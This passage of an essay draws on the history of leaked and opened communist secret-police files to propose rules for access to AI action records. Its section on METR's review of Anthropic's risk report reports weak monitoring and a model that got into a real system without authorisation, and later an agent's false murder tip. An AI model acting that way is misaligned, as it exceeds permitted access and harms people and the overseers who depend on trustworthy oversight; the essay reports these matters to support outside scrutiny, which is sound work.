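Much of the evidence was secret. Matyjek could read the file in the court's secret registry, but he couldn't copy it. He could take notes only in special notebooks that he had to leave there. He couldn't show the notes to an expert or use them to prepare his defence elsewhere, and his lawyer faced the same restrictions. The commissioner, who had powers like a prosecutor's, had full access to the old secret police files.

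In *Matyjek v. Poland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the proceedings had been unfair. It applied the principle of equality of arms, under which neither side may have a substantial advantage in presenting its case. The court accepted that a state may sometimes need to keep documents secret, but doubted that that need could still justify such tight restrictions on communist-era files. It didn't decide whether Matyjek had collaborated.

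For AI action records, the principle would be that anyone who uses a record against a person must let that person read, copy and rely on the same record. If the housing office disciplines Clara because the log shows her approving the label in four seconds, she needs the records themselves, not a summary by the office's lawyers, to see what was on her screen, how many other approvals were waiting, and whether her colleagues were any slower.

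Equal access can conflict with redaction. The office can see Ben's name and the details of Anna's sister's illness, but Anna can't. One solution is to bar the office from relying on anything it can't at least describe to her. The office would then have to get the sister's permission to show Anna the note, or argue its case against Anna without using the illness as evidence.

### METR and Anthropic's risk report

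Some outsiders already see records about AI that the public doesn't. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic redacted part of its evidence that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the full version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's conclusions in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

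The withheld examples made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could still agree with METR that the risk was low, but would probably trust the monitoring too much.

This review was limited because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report and because Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues published a statement with the review saying that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback didn't change their conclusions. Publishing a statement about redactions is a good practice for other reviews to copy.

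METR got much closer access for its next assessment. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said it couldn't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews, took no payment, and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

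The public and private versions of the risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026) compares them in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under a factor of two, and it called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

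METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know when important evidence is missing, though they can't judge it for themselves. Anthropic still decides what to redact, so it has far more control over METR than the Stasi had over a historian in the Berlin archive.

Outside readers can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for the security-test incidents described earlier. The search missed some transcripts, and staff noticed only in August, while collecting material for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the missed transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, in which a model had got into a real system without authorisation.

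### Who else should read AI action records?

These rules suggest, again by inference, how an operator could handle requests from people other than the affected party.

**Employers** need records to find out whether staff supervised an AI agent properly. German vetting is a good model because it is limited to a narrow question about a listed post and is done with the person's knowledge. After Anna complains, the office could check whether Clara opened the evidence before she approved the label. It shouldn't use the same log to rank caseworkers by speed, because that would encourage them to approve labels even faster.

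**Police** should get records only for a specific investigation into a serious crime, not to search everything the agent has read for tenants who might have done something wrong. They should send requests to the custodian, who would answer their question before handing over a copy. The same rules should apply to intelligence services, with stricter limits on information about people who aren't suspects.

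**Insurers** may have good or bad reasons to ask for the records. If Anna sues and the housing office is insured against such claims, its insurer needs to know what the agent did. But a rule like Article 5 should forbid a health insurer from asking about her sister's illness, because it would be using the information against someone who never gave it to the insurer.

Copying Article 5 literally would go too far, though, because a housing office may have a legal duty to investigate fraud, while the Stasi had no legitimate reason to bug the teacher's flat. A better rule would let the office use information for the purpose for which it lawfully collected it, and forbid the office to use it against anyone for other purposes unless the law allows this. Under that rule, the agent shouldn't have used Ben's noise complaint as evidence of fraud unless the law let the office reuse complaints this way.

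**Researchers and reporters** should propose a topic, such as how often the agent uses health information when it labels tenants, rather than ask what the agent has on Anna. To avoid Knabe's lottery, the office could publish how many records it holds for each month and type of action, so that researchers can tell whether a sample is complete. A researcher who finds a serious harm outside the topic, as Selvage found the spies, should be able to report it to the custodian. Article 27 is a partial precedent because it requires the archive to report certain crimes and threats that its own staff discover.

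**Developers** want records to fix faults and to train new models. Fixing the fault that led to Anna's label is close to the reason for keeping the record, and developers can usually do it with her name removed. But a model trained on the record may absorb details about Anna and reveal them to users who have no right to them. Nobody can then attach conditions to the information or reliably get it back. Developers should train only on records that no longer identify anyone, or on the records of people who have agreed. Removing names won't always make a record anonymous, as the deanonymisation studies showed.

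| Use of the record | Rule | Archive precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Anna challenges the label or seeks compensation | Allowed | People may use their own files, and authorities may use files for rehabilitation (Articles 3, 20 and 21) |
| A court hears her claim | Allowed, for the relevant entries | Courts may obtain records for listed purposes (Article 19) |
| The office examines Clara's approval | On conditions: a specific complaint, and Clara sees the same evidence | Vetting with the person's knowledge (Articles 20 and 21); *Matyjek* |
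| Police investigate a serious crime | On conditions: a listed crime and only the necessary entries | Article 23 |
| Researchers and reporters study the agent | On conditions: an approved topic and no onward sharing | Articles 32 to 34 |
| An outside evaluator reads unredacted records | On conditions: secrecy about individuals, and a public statement on redactions | Scholars who may see victims' names (Article 32); the archives offer no precedent for the statement |
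| The developer trains a model | On conditions: nobody identifiable, or consent | Copies may not serve another purpose (Articles 29 and 33) |
| A health insurer assesses Anna's sister | Forbidden | Article 5 |
| An intelligence service searches for tenants of interest | Forbidden | Article 25 |
| A reporter asks for everything on a named tenant | Forbidden without the tenant's consent | The archive's refusal of fishing requests |

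An operator could adopt these rules as its own policy, but the policy wouldn't bind a court, the police or a company that bought the records. The German limits work because they are law and apply to the people who receive the files as well as to the archive.

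## How were files leaked and used for blackmail and political attack?

Rules about who may use a file work only if the people with access obey them. In Czechoslovakia, Poland and Hungary, some of those people gave records to newspapers, used them against rivals or copied them wholesale.

### The Cibulka lists

The biggest Czechoslovak leak began with a parliamentary inquiry. In December 1990 a commission collected the StB's registers from its regional offices and turned them into a simple database to check members of parliament and senior officials. Somebody leaked a copy around the turn of 1992, according to *Evidence a svazky Státní bezpečnosti v polistopadové politice* (Tomek, 2021), a history of the StB files in politics after 1989.

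The copy reached Petr Cibulka, a former dissident who had spent almost five years in prison. He printed it in his newspaper in three instalments, starting on 4 June 1992, the day before a general election. Tomek puts the number of people named at about 120,000, while Time, which interviewed Cibulka, reports 160,000 names on three floppy disks.

The lists gave names, dates of birth and cover names, but not what anyone had done. They included eager informers, people who had lent the StB a flat for meetings, and people who had refused to help after the StB forced them to sign. Cibulka found many of his own dissident friends on the lists. Milan Hlavsa, a member of the underground rock band the Plastic People of the Universe, told Time that he had never signed anything and that the StB had listed him out of revenge.

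Cibulka faced no penalty for publishing the lists, although the vetting law banned publishing vetting results. The government once made him remove them from his website but later put its own list of about 100,000 names online, according to Time's *Czech Republic*. People could appeal an entry on the official list and have it corrected, The Week's *Informers outed* reports.

The Czech interior ministry counted 692 lawsuits between November 1991 and September 2001 from people who disputed their registration, and the state lost many of them. Some would have sued even if Cibulka had not published his lists, because the vetting law relied on the same registers.

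### The Macierewicz list

Also on 4 June 1992, Poland's interior minister, Antoni Macierewicz, took envelopes to parliament for the leaders of all its groups. The list inside named 64 people: three ministers, eight deputy ministers, three senior officials from the president's office, 39 members of the lower house and 11 senators, according to IPN's *W Sejmie o 31 rocznicy odwołania rządu Jana Olszewskiego* (2023). A second list went only to the president, the speakers of both houses and two senior judges. It named President Lech Wałęsa and Wiesław Chrzanowski, the speaker of the lower house.

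Macierewicz was carrying out a resolution that the lower house had passed a week earlier. But the government was close to collapse, and many people saw the lists as a desperate attempt to save it. Poboży (2020) recounts in *Wojna o pamięć* that parliament dismissed the government at Wałęsa's instigation 15 hours after the lists arrived.

The Constitutional Tribunal soon ruled the resolution unlawful. *Lustracja „po polsku”* (2011) reports that courts later cleared Wałęsa and Chrzanowski, but the papers from General Kiszczak's house reopened the argument about Wałęsa in 2016.

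That article describes the people on the lists as *registered* by the secret police as agents. Pawlak (2023), in *31. rocznica ujawnienia tzw. list Macierewicza* on the IPN's own website, describes the 64 as people who *collaborated*. A register entry alone can't prove collaboration, as the Czechoslovak candidates' cases showed.

### The exposure of Péter Medgyessy

In June 2002, weeks after Péter Medgyessy became Hungary's prime minister, the conservative daily Magyar Nemzet published a document showing that he had been a secret officer in communist counter-intelligence. The vetting judges had missed this because the vetting law mainly covered the branch that spied on domestic opponents. Medgyessy admitted it and said he had worked to stop the KGB from blocking Hungary's entry to the International Monetary Fund.

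The newspaper was close to Fidesz, which had just lost the election, so the timing looks political. But the document was genuine, and voters had good reason to want to know about it before the election. Medgyessy stayed in office until 2004, when he resigned over a dispute with his coalition partner.

### The Wildstein list

In late 2004 the IPN put a list of about 240,000 names on its reading-room computers to help researchers and journalists find files. Some entries also had a file number, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Joanna Szulc v. Poland* (2012). The list included secret police officers, informers, people the officers had thought of recruiting, and other people they kept files on.

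The journalist Bronisław Wildstein copied the list, and in January 2005 it appeared on the internet. The Independent reports that he made the copy legally and that it passed through colleagues and friends to an anonymous website with its own search engine. But Rautenberg (2005), in *Polish Secret Police List Opens Old Wounds*, calls the copying unlawful. According to Gokariksel (2019), in *History after State Socialism*, prosecutors never established how the list left the building, and Wildstein refused to explain, citing a journalist's right to protect sources.

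The website received up to 100,000 clicks a day, and traders sold the list on CDs to people without internet access. Many people called it a list of agents, but the IPN's board objected in its *Stanowisko Kolegium Instytutu Pamięci Narodowej* (2005) that only some of those listed had been informers. Poland's ombudsman, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2005), condemned how politicians and journalists used the list to vet the whole population without any protection for those named. The list also included agents still working for Poland, and the prime minister told the secret service to protect them.

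The list had no dates of birth, so readers couldn't tell people with the same name apart. Within about two weeks, 10,000 people had asked the IPN whether they were the person listed. The historian Antoni Dudek said honest people had nothing to worry about. Jadwiga Staniszkis, a well-known sociologist who wanted collaborators exposed, was on the list with a file number that suggested she had been an informer. The number was wrong, and IPN officials who knew her file quickly confirmed that she had been a victim. She said most people on the list had no such chance to clear themselves, but she soon defended publishing the list.

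The secret police repeatedly tried to recruit Joanna Szulc in the 1970s, and by her account she always refused. She had been asking for her file since February 2001. When she found her name on the list, she asked the IPN whether it referred to her. Parliament then gave the IPN 14 days to answer such questions, but she waited almost a year. The IPN confirmed that her details matched the list but did not tell her why she was on it.

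Szulc asked a court to declare that she had not been a collaborator. It refused because the list also included victims, so being on it was not an accusation. But this mixture had put everyone on the list under suspicion. She did not see all her documents until August 2011. The European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had violated her right to private life.

### Four ways to misuse a file

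These cases involve four mechanisms, and a single leak can combine several.

The Wildstein list got out because an authorised reader copied it in bulk. The IPN controlled who could enter the reading room, but a journalist entitled to look up names could leave with all of them. Cibulka's source also had access to StB records, according to Time.

**Selective release** lets an official choose which facts the public hears. Viliam Ciklamini, Czechoslovakia's first deputy interior minister, had been an officer in the secret police (StB) for 16 years. In 1990 he copied the StB's file on Ján Budaj, a leader of the Slovak democracy movement. He gave the copy to Slovakia's interior minister, blocked Budaj's appointment to a parliamentary post and told reporters what the file supposedly contained. The public couldn't check his claims because the file was secret. Tomek finds no proof in the surviving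 file that Budaj reported on anyone.

**Threats based on a file nobody else can check** leave few traces. In February 1990 Petr Pithart, then head of the Czech government, privately told the dissident Pavel Muraško to leave politics at once. Pithart had heard unofficially that Muraško was an StB collaborator and showed him no evidence. Muraško hesitated briefly, then left. The information was correct, but the same method could have removed an innocent person. Pithart later recalled that even people with nothing to hide were afraid, because anyone could accuse them and point to some document.

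Publishing an index without the files behind it turns a finding aid into an accusation. Cibulka and the Wildstein website both published lists of names this way, so readers couldn't look up the files.

Just before the June 1990 election, another deputy minister publicly accused Josef Bartončík, leader of the Czechoslovak People's Party, of being a long-standing StB collaborator. The only evidence was a register entry, though Tomek thinks it pointed to real collaboration. Parties had been checking their candidates against the files, and Tomek concludes that those that acted on the results lost out to those that didn't.

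### Does secrecy or publication do more harm?

When Hungary opened its database in November 2026, Prime Minister Péter Magyar argued that decades of restricted access had made blackmail and political pressure possible (Hürriyet Daily News). János Bóka, who leads the Fidesz group in parliament, objected that publishing documents "taken out of context and without any analysis" doesn't help anyone understand the past (Gaál 2026, *Hungary Publishes Communist-Era Informant Files Online*). Both had political reasons for their positions, since Magyar was blaming earlier governments and, by his count, Fidesz and its allies had rejected publication 25 times.

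The evidence for Magyar's claim is mostly of pressure and smears rather than proven blackmail. The cases of Muraško and Budaj fit the claim well, as does that of the caller who offered to sell Bärbel Bohley her own file. Successful blackmail normally stays secret, so the lack of proven cases doesn't show that it was rare.

The Czech experience since then gives Magyar some further support. A 2004 law gave almost anyone access to StB material, and Tomek counts relatively few scandals in recent decades. But Tomek credits this partly to parties avoiding risky candidates. Fewer people of working age also have a communist past. In 2020 the interior ministry checked 1,013 people and found ten with a relevant record.

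Both Bóka and Magyar can cite the Cibulka and Wildstein lists, and the watched people whom Hungary's own database wrongly presented as informers. These cases support Magyar because a list did most harm when readers could see the accusation but not the evidence. The StB's files were still secret when Cibulka published his list, and Szulc suffered for years because the IPN kept documents from her after the whole country had seen her name.

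Full access also has drawbacks. In 2005 Václav Havel and other former Czech dissidents asked the government to restrict the files again, because strangers could now read what the StB had gathered about people's private lives. The government left access as it was.

Hungary's archive must publish the recruitment files by 25 February 2027, almost four months after the names, but they will give more details on only about 9,000 of the 50,000 to 60,000 people listed. The historian László Eörsi expects the files to clear up some misunderstandings. He knows of people who signed up as informers, never reported and took great risks by turning against the authorities. Most people on the list will have no published recruitment file that could show whether they did the same. The foreign intelligence records remain closed, so anyone who can read them still has an advantage over the people in them.

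### Penalties

Germany's Stasi Records Act makes it a crime to publish personal data about persons concerned or third parties from protected records without their consent. The penalty under Article 44, in the edition from the Federal Commissioner for the Stasi Records, is up to three years in prison or a fine. Article 45 adds fines of up to €250,000 for private holders who fail to report or hand over records. Article 46 spared people who had obtained files illegally from punishment if they reported them within three months of the act taking effect.

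Article 44 doesn't protect informers, so it wouldn't cover a list of informers alone. It would cover a German equivalent of the Wildstein list, which also included people the secret police had spied on. It is unclear whether a German court has ever convicted anyone under Article 44.

Penalties were rare in the other countries. The Czechoslovak government dismissed Ciklamini, but a military prosecutor dropped the defamation case against him because he might have believed the accusations. The prosecutor also saw no breach of secrecy. Wildstein lost his newspaper job, but no court held him or the IPN liable. Macierewicz later became Poland's defence minister.

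### Leaks of AI conversations

AI companies have already exposed far more material than these lists contained. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret access keys. In early 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that the app Chat & Ask AI had similarly exposed about 300 million messages from 25 million users.

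Agents' records have leaked too. In February 2026 Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed private messages between agents, 35,000 e-mail addresses and about 1.5 million access tokens. An access token lets its holder act as the agent, so a thief could also have added false entries to the record.

These three cases resemble bulk copying, except that the reader didn't need authorisation. The figures are for what someone could have taken, because researchers found the gaps and the companies closed them. A closer match to Wildstein's copying emerged in December 2025, when the security company Koi reported that browser extensions with more than eight million users were collecting users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, and that the data was going to marketers. Users had given the extensions permission to run in the browser, but few would have expected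 them to copy their chats.

Shared AI chats spread much as the Wildstein list did, from a small group of people to anyone with a search engine. In August 2025 Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in search results. When users pressed a "share" button to make a link for someone, Grok put the conversation on a public page without warning them. Shared ChatGPT conversations also appeared in search results that summer, although users had ticked a box to make them searchable. OpenAI removed the option.

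Both sides in a lawsuit have selectively released AI records. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and quoted his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the excerpts needed more context, quoted others, and gave the court the transcripts under seal. Each side had a legitimate reason to quote the record, but the public could not judge whether either selection was fair. The judge could read the rest of the transcripts, which no one could do in Budaj's case.

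None of these AI cases involved a known threat to expose a particular user. But people tell chatbots the kinds of things they tell therapists, and a theft from the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo shows how such threats could work. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients wrote to many of them individually, demanding €200 in bitcoin to keep their therapy notes private.

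These incidents also include no clear example of an index published without its files. But the housing office could easily create such an index by exporting a list of every tenant marked "possible fraud". Anna would be on it with people who had actually committed fraud, and nobody could tell from the list who had and who hadn't.

### Controls on readers

The following controls are inferences from these cases, though German law already requires some of them for the Stasi files.

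**The log of readers suggested earlier should also record why they read each file.** Article 40 of the German act requires the archive to log each access to the records and the reason for it. The archive must also keep, for at least ten years, a note of what it passed on, when and to whom. Czechoslovakia had no such log in 1990, when politicians accused the interior minister, Richard Sacher, of mishandling files on members of parliament. Sacher said that others had searched the records without his knowledge and that he had locked the cards in his safe to protect them. President Havel asked the philosopher Ladislav Hejdánek, who had no expertise in the files, to establish the truth. Hejdánek blamed Sacher, but Sacher stayed in office until the election.

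With a reader log, Havel could have checked who opened which file. If the housing office keeps such a log, someone outside the team that runs the agent should review it for searches that don't match an open case. The log also needs protection, because it shows whom the office is interested in.

**Limits on bulk export should count people rather than files.** The Wildstein list was a single document, so a limit of ten files a day would not have stopped Wildstein from taking it. With a limit of 100 names a day, copying its 240,000 names would have taken 2,400 working days, or about ten years. The German act goes further and bans automated retrieval systems for passing on data. Researchers complain that they can't see the registers, but that restriction also makes it much harder to take a complete list.

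An operator can't always refuse large exports, since auditors sometimes need them. It could let auditors run their analysis on its own computers and take away only the results. If an auditor has to take a copy, the software could add a few invented record numbers that are different in each copy. If the copy later appeared online, the operator could use those numbers to identify whose it was.

Releasing a record about a named person should require two people, one of them from outside the organisation. The second person should read the whole record and ask what the proposed excerpt leaves out. In Budaj's case, that person would have asked to see a report Budaj had written. This control is weaker when the two people are political allies, and it might not have stopped Macierewicz, whose resolution had a parliamentary majority behind it.

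**People named in a leak should also get the equal access that Matyjek was denied.** After the list appeared, Szulc waited more than six years to read documents that officials could open at any time. If somebody leaked the list of "possible fraud" tenants, the housing office should tell Anna within days whether she is on it, what the label was based on and whether the label has been withdrawn. The answer should also state her role, which the Polish certificate did not do, so that it is useful to show other people. She should also see anything the office quotes about her in public, redacted as before.

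Tamper evidence can also help a blackmailer, because a record that Anna can verify is more convincing to other people too. The office could partly solve this by storing the salts described earlier separately from the text. Someone who stole only the text couldn't then use the fingerprints to prove that it was genuine, but Anna could still get the salts from the office if she needed to prove what the record originally contained.

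## When should closed records be opened?

Germany let people read their Stasi files about two years after communist rule collapsed. Latvia waited 27 years to put the KGB's informer cards online, and Hungary waited 36 years to publish its registers of informers.

| | Germany | Latvia | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | January 1992 | December 2018 | November 2026 |
| What opened | Whole files, to the people in them | Informer cards, to everyone | Informer registers, to everyone |
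| Age by then of someone who was 30 in 1970 | 52 | 78 | 86 |

The three openings differed in more than timing, so nobody can say how much of what followed was due to delay, but some effects of waiting are clear.

### What the delay changed

More than half a million people applied to see their Stasi files in 1992. Most of the officers and informers in those files were still alive, so readers could ask them for an explanation. Timothy Garton Ash tracked down and interviewed the people who had reported on him and the officers who had run them. Prosecutors also got the files in time to use them. After 2 October 2000 they could bring new charges only for the gravest East German crimes, such as murder, so an archive that opened in 2001 would have been of little use to them.

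Opening the files early also hurt people. Gerhard Riege, a law professor and member of the Bundestag, killed himself in February 1992 after his contacts with the Stasi in the 1950s became public. In 2026, hardly anyone who had such contacts in the 1950s still has a career that exposure could damage.

Latvia took over the KGB's offices in Riga after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991. The KGB had already moved most of its files to Russia but had left more than 4,000 informer cards behind. Some Latvians suspect that it left the cards on purpose, to make them distrust each other. Under a 1994 law, officials could check people against the cards and courts could decide whether someone had collaborated. Parliament tried to publish the cards in the 2000s, but President Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga sent the legislation back because a card did not prove collaboration. The National Archives put them online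 on 20 December 2018.

A Latvian card gives a person's name, cover name and recruitment details, but not what they reported. The files that might explain the card are in Russia, and many of the officers who filled in the cards have died or left. Waiting therefore made the cards harder to interpret and brought no new evidence. Meanwhile, the public had to guess who was in the index, though a small group of officials knew.

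Hungary's officials had the same advantage for longer. Péter Medgyessy's past came out in 2002, after an election in which somebody had the document but voters hadn't seen it. The delay didn't reduce public curiosity. In the first five days, 1.1 million people searched the Hungarian lists, equivalent to more than one in nine of the population.

### How Hungary opened its files

On 3 March 2026, less than six weeks before the election that removed Viktor Orbán's government, the Hungarian parliament's justice committee refused to put an opposition bill on the agenda (Országgyűlés Igazságügyi Bizottsága, *Értesítés tárgysorozatba vételre vonatkozó döntésről*, 2026). The bill would have made the secret police's past more transparent and barred its career officers from some public posts (Országgyűlés, *Az állambiztonsági múlt átláthatóvá tételéről*, 2026).

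On 7 July the new parliament voted 180 to 0, with eight abstentions, to publish the main registers on 22 October, the day before the 70th anniversary of the 1956 revolution, according to Népszava's *Elfogadta az Országgyűlés a törvényt az ügynökakták nyilvánosságra hozataláról* (2026). The law also set up a committee to advise on which classified files could be opened.

A fuller law passed on 15 September by 149 votes to 0, with 35 abstentions. Most Fidesz members abstained, according to Ancsy (2026) in *Elfogadták az új ügynökakta-szabályozást*. Népszava's *Megszavazták az ügynökakták nyilvánosságáról szóló törvényt* (2026) reports that the law made the Historical Archives the central holder of the files and gave relatives more rights. People who had been under surveillance could now learn the identity of the officers who had handled their case, as well as that of the informers, whom the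 2003 law had already covered. Barta (2026), in *Szélesre nyitják az ügynökaktákat, a hatos kartonok adatai is felkerülnek az internetre*, reports that the law also gave anyone holding such files illegally six months to hand them over.

On 13 October parliament put the publication date back, according to Németh (2026), in *Hivatalos*. The searchable database went online on 4 November with the names of 50,000 to 60,000 people. Gaál describes the three kinds of record in it:

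- **Number 6 cards** have an informer's personal details on the front and key information about their activities on the back.
- **"B" logs** list the informers who had a recruitment file.
- **The network database** is the register from the magnetic tapes, with personal details and cover names.

The recruitment files, in which officers described each informer's career, must follow by 25 February 2027. The archive will redact some personal information, including people's sexual orientation, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The foreign intelligence branch's records stay closed. Magyar said they still matter to national security and that publishing them could cause serious international problems. That may be true of some records, but a branch that closed in 1990 must also have left many that no longer endanger anyone.

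### What the data protection authority objected to

Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH (2026), reviewed a draft of the September law in July. It objected mainly that the draft made openness the general rule for informers and officers and also for people under surveillance and third parties. The state had already wronged the latter two groups, and the authority argued that the state should not harm them further by letting others read what it had collected.

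The draft kept information about health, addiction and sexual life out of some or all of the public data, but not information about religion, ethnicity or political opinion, without explaining the difference. It also failed to protect criminal records, although the regime had convicted people on invented charges. The authority wanted archivists to hide criminal records, along with accounts of childhood poverty or violence at home, when they concerned people under surveillance or third parties.

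NAIH was also sceptical about redaction. Initials can identify a person, and so can an unusual job. If an archivist hides someone's religion but leaves in their repeated meetings with the priest of a certain church, the reader can work it out. A researcher who has heard from a friend that two people met on a certain day can use the date to fill in both blacked-out names. NAIH wanted the archive to publish its redaction method and to consider what each applicant already knew. Publishing the method is easy, but considering what the reader already knows would be hard for a researcher's request and impossible for a public website.

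### The argument over the opening

Magyar put most of the blame on the party leaders who had built the system and the officers who had recruited informers with blackmail, money or threats. Zoltán Tarr, the minister for social relations and culture, argued that decades of partial disclosure had turned the files into political weapons, because people saw only fragments and had no established way of interpreting them. János Bóka of Fidesz accused the government of using the release to divide people and distract them from the country's problems. He also said nobody would ever know exactly who had collaborated and why, because many of those involved are dead and some documents are gone.

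Bóka is right about that, but his party led the government for 20 of the years when those people were dying. The historian László Eörsi called the release "better late than never" and predicted some hysteria in the following months.

The mistake over 164 watched people then dominated the news. Magyar apologised in parliament, according to Newpost's *Ουγγαρία* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The sociologist Andrea Szabó said this wasn't quite the catharsis people had expected. Readers also noticed omissions, including the file of a former prime minister whose past had come out more than 20 years earlier.

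Newpost also reports that a number 6 card proves only that the secret police tried to recruit someone, not that the person agreed. But the archive's director says the paper sources list only real members of the network. Two weeks after the launch would have been a bad time to settle this disagreement, because readers need to know what a card means before they look up a neighbour.

### Was it sound to publish the names first?

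There was a good argument for releasing the names quickly. Earlier governments had refused for decades, a later one might have refused again, and nobody can withdraw names that a million people have already searched. The names were also much easier to prepare than thousands of files that archivists must read and redact.

But the recruitment files were due only 16 weeks later. After 36 years, that extra wait would have done little harm, and about 9,000 people would have appeared together with the papers that explain their cases. Those who released the records could at least have asked readers to look at a person's file before judging that person.

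The order makes no difference for the other 82 to 85 per cent of the people listed, who have no file to come in February. They needed a more careful entry. It could have stated which register the name came from, what that register proves, and whether any file survives.

The archive could also have let people check their own entries for a month before it opened the database to everyone. Sándor Lezsák would have spotted the mistake about him immediately. Some people would have used the month to prepare a lie or a lawsuit, but that seems a minor drawback. The timetable did not allow this, since the archive received the tape data only 30 days before the launch. Parliament had chosen the original date for its symbolism, before anybody had checked the data.

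### Why politicians postpone or promise openness

In *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010), the political scientist Monika Nalepa asks why the former opposition in Poland and Hungary mostly kept its word to the communists for several years after entering government. The communist leaders had negotiated their way out of power in 1989, trusting the opposition not to punish them afterwards, and nothing obvious stopped it from doing so once it governed.

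Nalepa compares this to a problem described by the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can solve this by revealing one of his own damaging secrets to the kidnapper, so that each can harm the other. In eastern Europe, the damaging secret was the number of informers inside the opposition. Opposition leaders didn't know how many there were, but the communists had a good idea. Opening the files might therefore have hurt the new government more than the old one.

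A simple calculation, not Nalepa's own, illustrates this. Suppose a party gains one point of support for each rival the files expose and loses two for each of its own members. A party that expects the files to expose ten rivals and six of its own members would lose two points, so it has reason to wait. A new party with the same ten rivals but only one informer would gain eight points, so it has reason to promise openness.

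This also explains why the promises were eventually broken. Parties with fewer informers won seats and started to demand vetting. The communists' successors sometimes responded by supporting a mild law. Moderate members of parliament who might have chosen a harsh law over no law were less likely to vote for one once a mild law existed.

Nalepa supports the argument with interviews with politicians, opinion surveys and the history of vetting laws in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Czechoslovakia fits the argument well. The opposition there was small, the regime collapsed within weeks without a long negotiation, and parliament passed a vetting law as early as 1991. The argument's weakness is that nobody can count the informers in each party, let alone establish how many its leaders believed there were at the time. Politicians also had other reasons to wait, such as an economic crisis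 or honest doubts about the files.

Hungary in 2026 fits only partly. Magyar's Tisza party is new, and anyone who was an adult in 1989 is now at least 55, so the party had little to fear from opening the files. But Fidesz began in 1988 as a youth party that didn't admit anyone over 35, so it should have had fewer informers than its older rivals. Rumours that Orbán had been an informer proved wrong, at least according to the published records. Fidesz's long resistance to opening the files must have had some other cause. Perhaps it was protecting the interests of allies and later recruits, or found it useful to know what others didn't.

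Nalepa's argument implies that an organisation should set the rules for opening AI action records before it knows whom the records will embarrass. Otherwise, a new mayor will readily open the previous administration's logs but find reasons to delay opening their own.

### A fixed date or a triggering event

What follows about AI is inference, except where it reports actual releases and rules.

The simplest rule is to open records on a **fixed date**. This doesn't depend on a request or a scandal, but it works only if extensions are hard to get. In 1992 the US Congress ordered all records on the assassination of President Kennedy to be released within 25 years, unless the president certified that a release would do identifiable harm. The president was therefore able to extend the secrecy while also being in charge of the agencies that wanted it. After the deadline came in October 2017, Presidents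 Trump and Biden postponed the release of some records several times, and the government published the last large batch only in March 2025.

A fixed date is also too slow for urgent cases. If an AI agent has been making the same mistake for months, people need to know before it harms anyone else. A **triggering event** can open the relevant records early. Aviation has a similar rule. A cockpit voice recorder overwrites old sound, and normally nobody listens to it. After a serious accident, US investigators listen to the recording and later publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The law forbids them to publish the sound, which protects the crew and their families.

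The housing office could adopt a similar rule for serious harm, such as a tenant losing a home because of an agent's action, or the same error affecting more than 100 people. Someone outside the office should decide whether such harm has occurred. But the rule doesn't help when nobody notices the harm. A plane crash is obvious, whereas Anthropic took more than two months to find and report its agent's false murder tip.

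### Requests under public records law

Members of the public can already ask for some official AI records. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. The department released only what he had written as a minister. The contents were harmless, but the release showed that a minister's exchanges with a chatbot can be official information. New Scientist had less success when it asked how staff around the prime minister were using the government's own chatbot.

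In 2025, the Washington State cities of Everett and Bellingham released thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs to reporters from the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX. Staff had used ChatGPT to draft replies to residents, social media posts and policy documents. In one Bellingham chat, an employee asked for contract requirements that would exclude a particular supplier. An outsider would have had little chance of discovering this from the finished contract documents.

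National archives have begun to apply their existing rules to AI records. The National Archives of Australia treats information that an agency creates or receives through AI as a government record, and how long the agency must keep it depends on the business it documents. Archives New Zealand also applies its ordinary public records law. This is sensible, since a fraud decision is just as important when a machine drafts it. But the rules were developed for documents that people write and file, and an AI agent can produce more entries in a day than an official can read in a month.

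That volume makes it easy for public bodies to refuse requests. A British council may reject a request if finding the information would cost more than £450, which is 18 hours of work at the official rate of £25 an hour. If staff need two minutes to check whether an entry is relevant, they reach the limit after 540 entries. An operator that wants its records to be open must therefore be able to search them by date and type of action, because a badly organised log would in effect remain secret.

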